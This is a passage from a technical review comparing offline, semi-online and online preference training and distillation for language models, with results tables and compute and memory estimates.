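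Moving probability outside the data isn't always harmful. Suppose a model scores answers only by their level of detail, and people preferred the moderately detailed answers in its data to the brief ones. DPO raises the probability of very detailed answers most, and both kinds of answer in the data can become less likely. This is the right outcome if very detailed answers are the best. Song and colleagues make the same point with a linear model, in which DPO finds the best response even though it never appears in the data.

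### The order of the data

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested five possible reasons for the gap. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model, treated its preferences as ground truth, and used it to relabel four public datasets. Offline training used these labels directly, while online training used a smaller preference model trained on them. Both trained 770-million-parameter T5 policies with the IPO loss.

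At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally had higher win rates, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so tuning doesn't explain the online policies' advantage.

One experiment tested coverage by saving every pair from an online run and using the pairs for offline training in random order. Training on them in their original order would have reproduced the online run exactly, so the two runs differed only in order. Shuffling removed most of online training's advantage, except on a dataset of chatbot conversations, where the shuffled data did almost as well as online training. Light shuffling did no harm, so data can be slightly out of date without losing its value, but beyond some point more shuffling made the results much worse.

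Better responses did not close the gap with online training either. When Tang and colleagues trained offline on pairs written by the finished online policy, the resulting model was only slightly better than the starting model. Pairs worked better if at least one of the two responses came from the starting model. This is probably because the starting model would almost never write the finished policy's responses, so changing their relative probability has little effect on what it does write.

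Ranking ability didn't explain the gap between online and offline training. Policies trained offline ranked 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly, while policies trained online ranked them no better than chance and still wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy had little relation to the win rate.

The result depended on the loss. When the researchers fine-tuned only on the better response of each pair, shuffled online data worked about as well as live training, so coverage may explain most of the gap for imitation. With IPO, larger policies of up to 11 billion parameters also made better use of shuffled data on two of three tasks, while ordinary offline training caught up more slowly. These models are small by current standards, and none of the tests used score gaps or softmax targets.

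### Judging can be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues looked for an explanation that would hold even with the same loss and regularisation. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used DPO throughout. For the online version, they drew 25 summaries per prompt from a policy, ranked them with a reward model, and ran DPO on the best and the worst. This version did better, as judged by GPT-4o, than DPO on the original human-labelled pairs, even though the reward model was trained on the same pairs.

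They call this online DPO, but as they describe it, each round of sampling and scoring came before the training that used it. In that sense it is offline reward annotation with reference samples. The result therefore supports offline training on a reward model's judgments.

Swamy and colleagues also replaced the original pairs, which came from a variety of models, with pairs from the starting policy, labelled by GPT-4o. A round of reward-model annotation then did only about as well as ordinary DPO. This agrees with NVIDIA's result, in which scores and labels tied on reference samples. However, a new round that started from the DPO policy still improved it, without any new human labels. New samples from a policy that has already changed therefore seem useful in themselves.

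As in the relabelled-dialogue experiment described at the start, the reward model judged new pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, though both learned from the same data. Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a response is easier than producing one. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding the route requires knowing the right direction at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples, so a reward model can learn more from the same pairs than a policy can. Training against the reward model then limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

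The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Reward models much smaller than the policy were nearly as good at picking the best of several summaries, which is expected if judging summaries is easy. The researchers also argue that rival explanations fit their results less well. For example, nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, so the benefit doesn't come just from having more samples. All of these experiments used the same task.

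If the explanation is right, it is mainly a reason to train an explicit reward model, which offline distillation also does. Live sampling helps with the next step, training the student from the reward model's scores. A student that fits a few stored scores per prompt can still differ from the reward model's optimal policy on other responses, and sampling new responses shows where.

### Refreshing the responses

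A developer can get much of this benefit by replacing the stored responses from time to time. Sun and colleagues ran three rounds with the 70B model and the KL loss. Before each new offline round, they sampled and scored new responses from the latest policy, which also became the new reference policy. The table shows win rates over the original model on new lmsys prompts.

| Round | Offline | Online |
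|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 88.3% |
| 3 | 90.3% | 90.1% |

After three rounds the win rates were level, though the online model had a slightly higher average score (6.06 against 5.98) and a small lead on AlpacaEval prompts. DPO on the 8B model also improved over three offline rounds, from 68.0% to 83.0%, more than a single online run achieved. The later rounds used new prompts as well as new responses, so the new responses may not account for all of the gain. The judge supplied the scores in every round, and a weaker reward model might not have supported as many rounds.

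Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the model that writes the responses receives the latest weights. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and separately on chat, where a reward model scored the responses. The table gives accuracy on Math500, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate with GPT-4 as judge, and the Arena-Hard score with GPT-4o as judge.

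| Training | Weights updated | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | every 100 steps | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | every 5 steps | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | every step | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

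In mathematics, responses up to 100 steps old worked as well as new ones. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that a little shuffling does no harm. In chat, an interval of 100 steps made training unstable, but intervals of 5 or 10 steps gave most of the benefit of online training. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts for up to 1,500 steps, or nearly 47 passes, so the offline result might have been better with a broader dataset.

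Lanchantin and colleagues also tried pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one, which made no substantial difference. This finding and NVIDIA's results with four responses suggest that keeping the samples up to date matters more than extracting more comparisons from the same samples.

Frequent updates have side effects. In mathematics, the models' choice of words became much more predictable during online and semi-online training. In chat, responses tended to get longer because the reward model gave longer ones higher scores. Online training on chat alone also lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%.

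### What each option costs

A worked example shows where offline training saves compute. Suppose a developer has an 8-billion-parameter policy, a reward model of the same size and 60,000 prompts. Four 1,000-token responses to each prompt total 240 million tokens. Assume one GPU can generate 5,000 tokens a second or score 25,000, and training on a token takes three times as long as scoring it. The prompts are short enough to ignore.

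| Step | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Write the responses | 13.3 |
| Score them | 2.7 |
| Compute reference log-probabilities | 2.7 |
| Train on them once | 8.0 |
| Total | 26.7 |

An online run that uses each response once performs the same steps on the same number of tokens, so it also takes 26.7 hours. Offline training saves compute when the developer reuses the data. To try nine combinations of learning rate and β, the developer runs the first three steps once and trains nine times, which takes 91 hours in total. Nine online runs would take 240 hours. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, scoring takes 23.3 hours, and the totals rise to 111 hours offline and 426 hours online. If scored responses already exist, as with UltraFeedback, offline training also saves the compute needed to generate them. Three offline rounds with new responses each time take about as long as three online runs.

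The estimate leaves out idle time, which can be considerable when GPUs wait for the longest response in a batch. This may be one reason the stored teacher probabilities described earlier saved so many GPU hours even in single runs. Offline generation can also run on whatever machines are free. Semi-online training has some of this flexibility, because it can generate all the responses for an interval in parallel.

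Even a single online run needs more memory than an offline one. Training typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimizer values, or 128 GB here. Offline training needs additional memory only for the intermediate results of the current batch. Online training also has to hold the reference policy, the reward model and usually a separate copy of the policy that writes the responses, at 16 GB each, for a total of 176 GB. PPO's value network can add another 128 GB. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and at least 8 more for generation.

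However, stored responses go out of date. A second pass over the data takes only 8 hours in the example, but by then the policy differs from the model that wrote the responses. Reuse is therefore most useful for making small changes to the policy and for comparing settings.

### Practice in 2026

Online reinforcement learning is now standard in training reasoning models. DeepSeek used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, on problems with checkable answers. NVIDIA used RLOO to train its 2024 chat model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. Sun and colleagues recommend repeated online training when a strong reward model or answer checker is available. They recommend repeated offline training, which Meta used for Llama 3, when people can keep labelling new responses.

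Distillation from a stronger language model has also become common. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) cites DeepSeek-V4 as a recent example. The student learns from its own text in the on-policy version, described earlier, and from text the teacher wrote in the off-policy version.

A study from September 2026 compares on-policy and off-policy distillation while keeping everything else the same. The students were 1-billion-parameter Llama models trained on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher for each task. The best average accuracy was 72% on-policy and 73% off-policy. The choice of loss affected accuracy more than the choice between on-policy and off-policy training. With KL(teacher ‖ student), accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% whichever model wrote the text. With KL(student ‖ teacher), it ranged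 from 35% to 72% and depended heavily on the learning rate.

On-policy training did better on harder problems. Students that had learned to combine three numbers to reach a target scored 10 to 15 points higher on a four-number version if they had trained on their own text. This lead did not reliably last through a later round of reinforcement learning. The students were small, and most of the answers were short. In a single test with longer mathematical solutions, on-policy training with KL(student ‖ teacher) did best.

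Piskorz and colleagues trained these students to match token probabilities and did not test losses on reward scores, but the cause of their result may apply to those losses too. The gradient of KL(teacher ‖ student) depends on the difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, while the gradient of KL(student ‖ teacher) contains a log-ratio with no upper limit. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss on softmax targets has the same bounded form, so this loss may tolerate outdated samples better than KL(student ‖ teacher).

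A similar pattern appears in rerankers, models that sort search results by relevance. In *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO*, Prabhakar, Pan and Ankisettipalli (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The table shows ranking quality as nDCG@6, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top.

| Training | Familiar kinds of search | 11 new tasks | All 126 new tasks |
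|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, matching the teacher's scores for the whole list | 0.761 | 0.721 | 0.656 |
| Offline, matching the teacher's pairwise preferences | 0.751 | 0.742 | 0.652 |
| Online, rewards for the student's own rankings | 0.762 | 0.767 | 0.681 |

Online training and offline list matching scored almost the same on familiar searches. List matching was 4.6 points behind on the 11 new tasks and 2.4 points behind over all 126 tasks. When the teacher supplied the rankings but the student still learned from rewards, the student scored 0.736 on the 11 new tasks, 3.1 points behind online training. This is a cleaner test of whether to use the teacher's samples or the student's, because the student learns from rewards in both cases. Most of these variants had only one training run.

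Here, the student can sample new rankings during training without the teacher having to score them live. Each search has a fixed set of documents, and the teacher's score for each document doesn't depend on the ranking. A developer could therefore store the scores once and use them to compute the reward for any ranking the student tries. But a language model has far too many possible responses to score them all in advance.

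Offline scoring is also still used for text, for example in the Apertus models and the SWE-OPD coding agent. Some developers combine it with online training. *DecisionRank* (October 2026) describes rerankers of up to 8 billion parameters that learn both from rankings the teacher prepared in advance and from its feedback during training.
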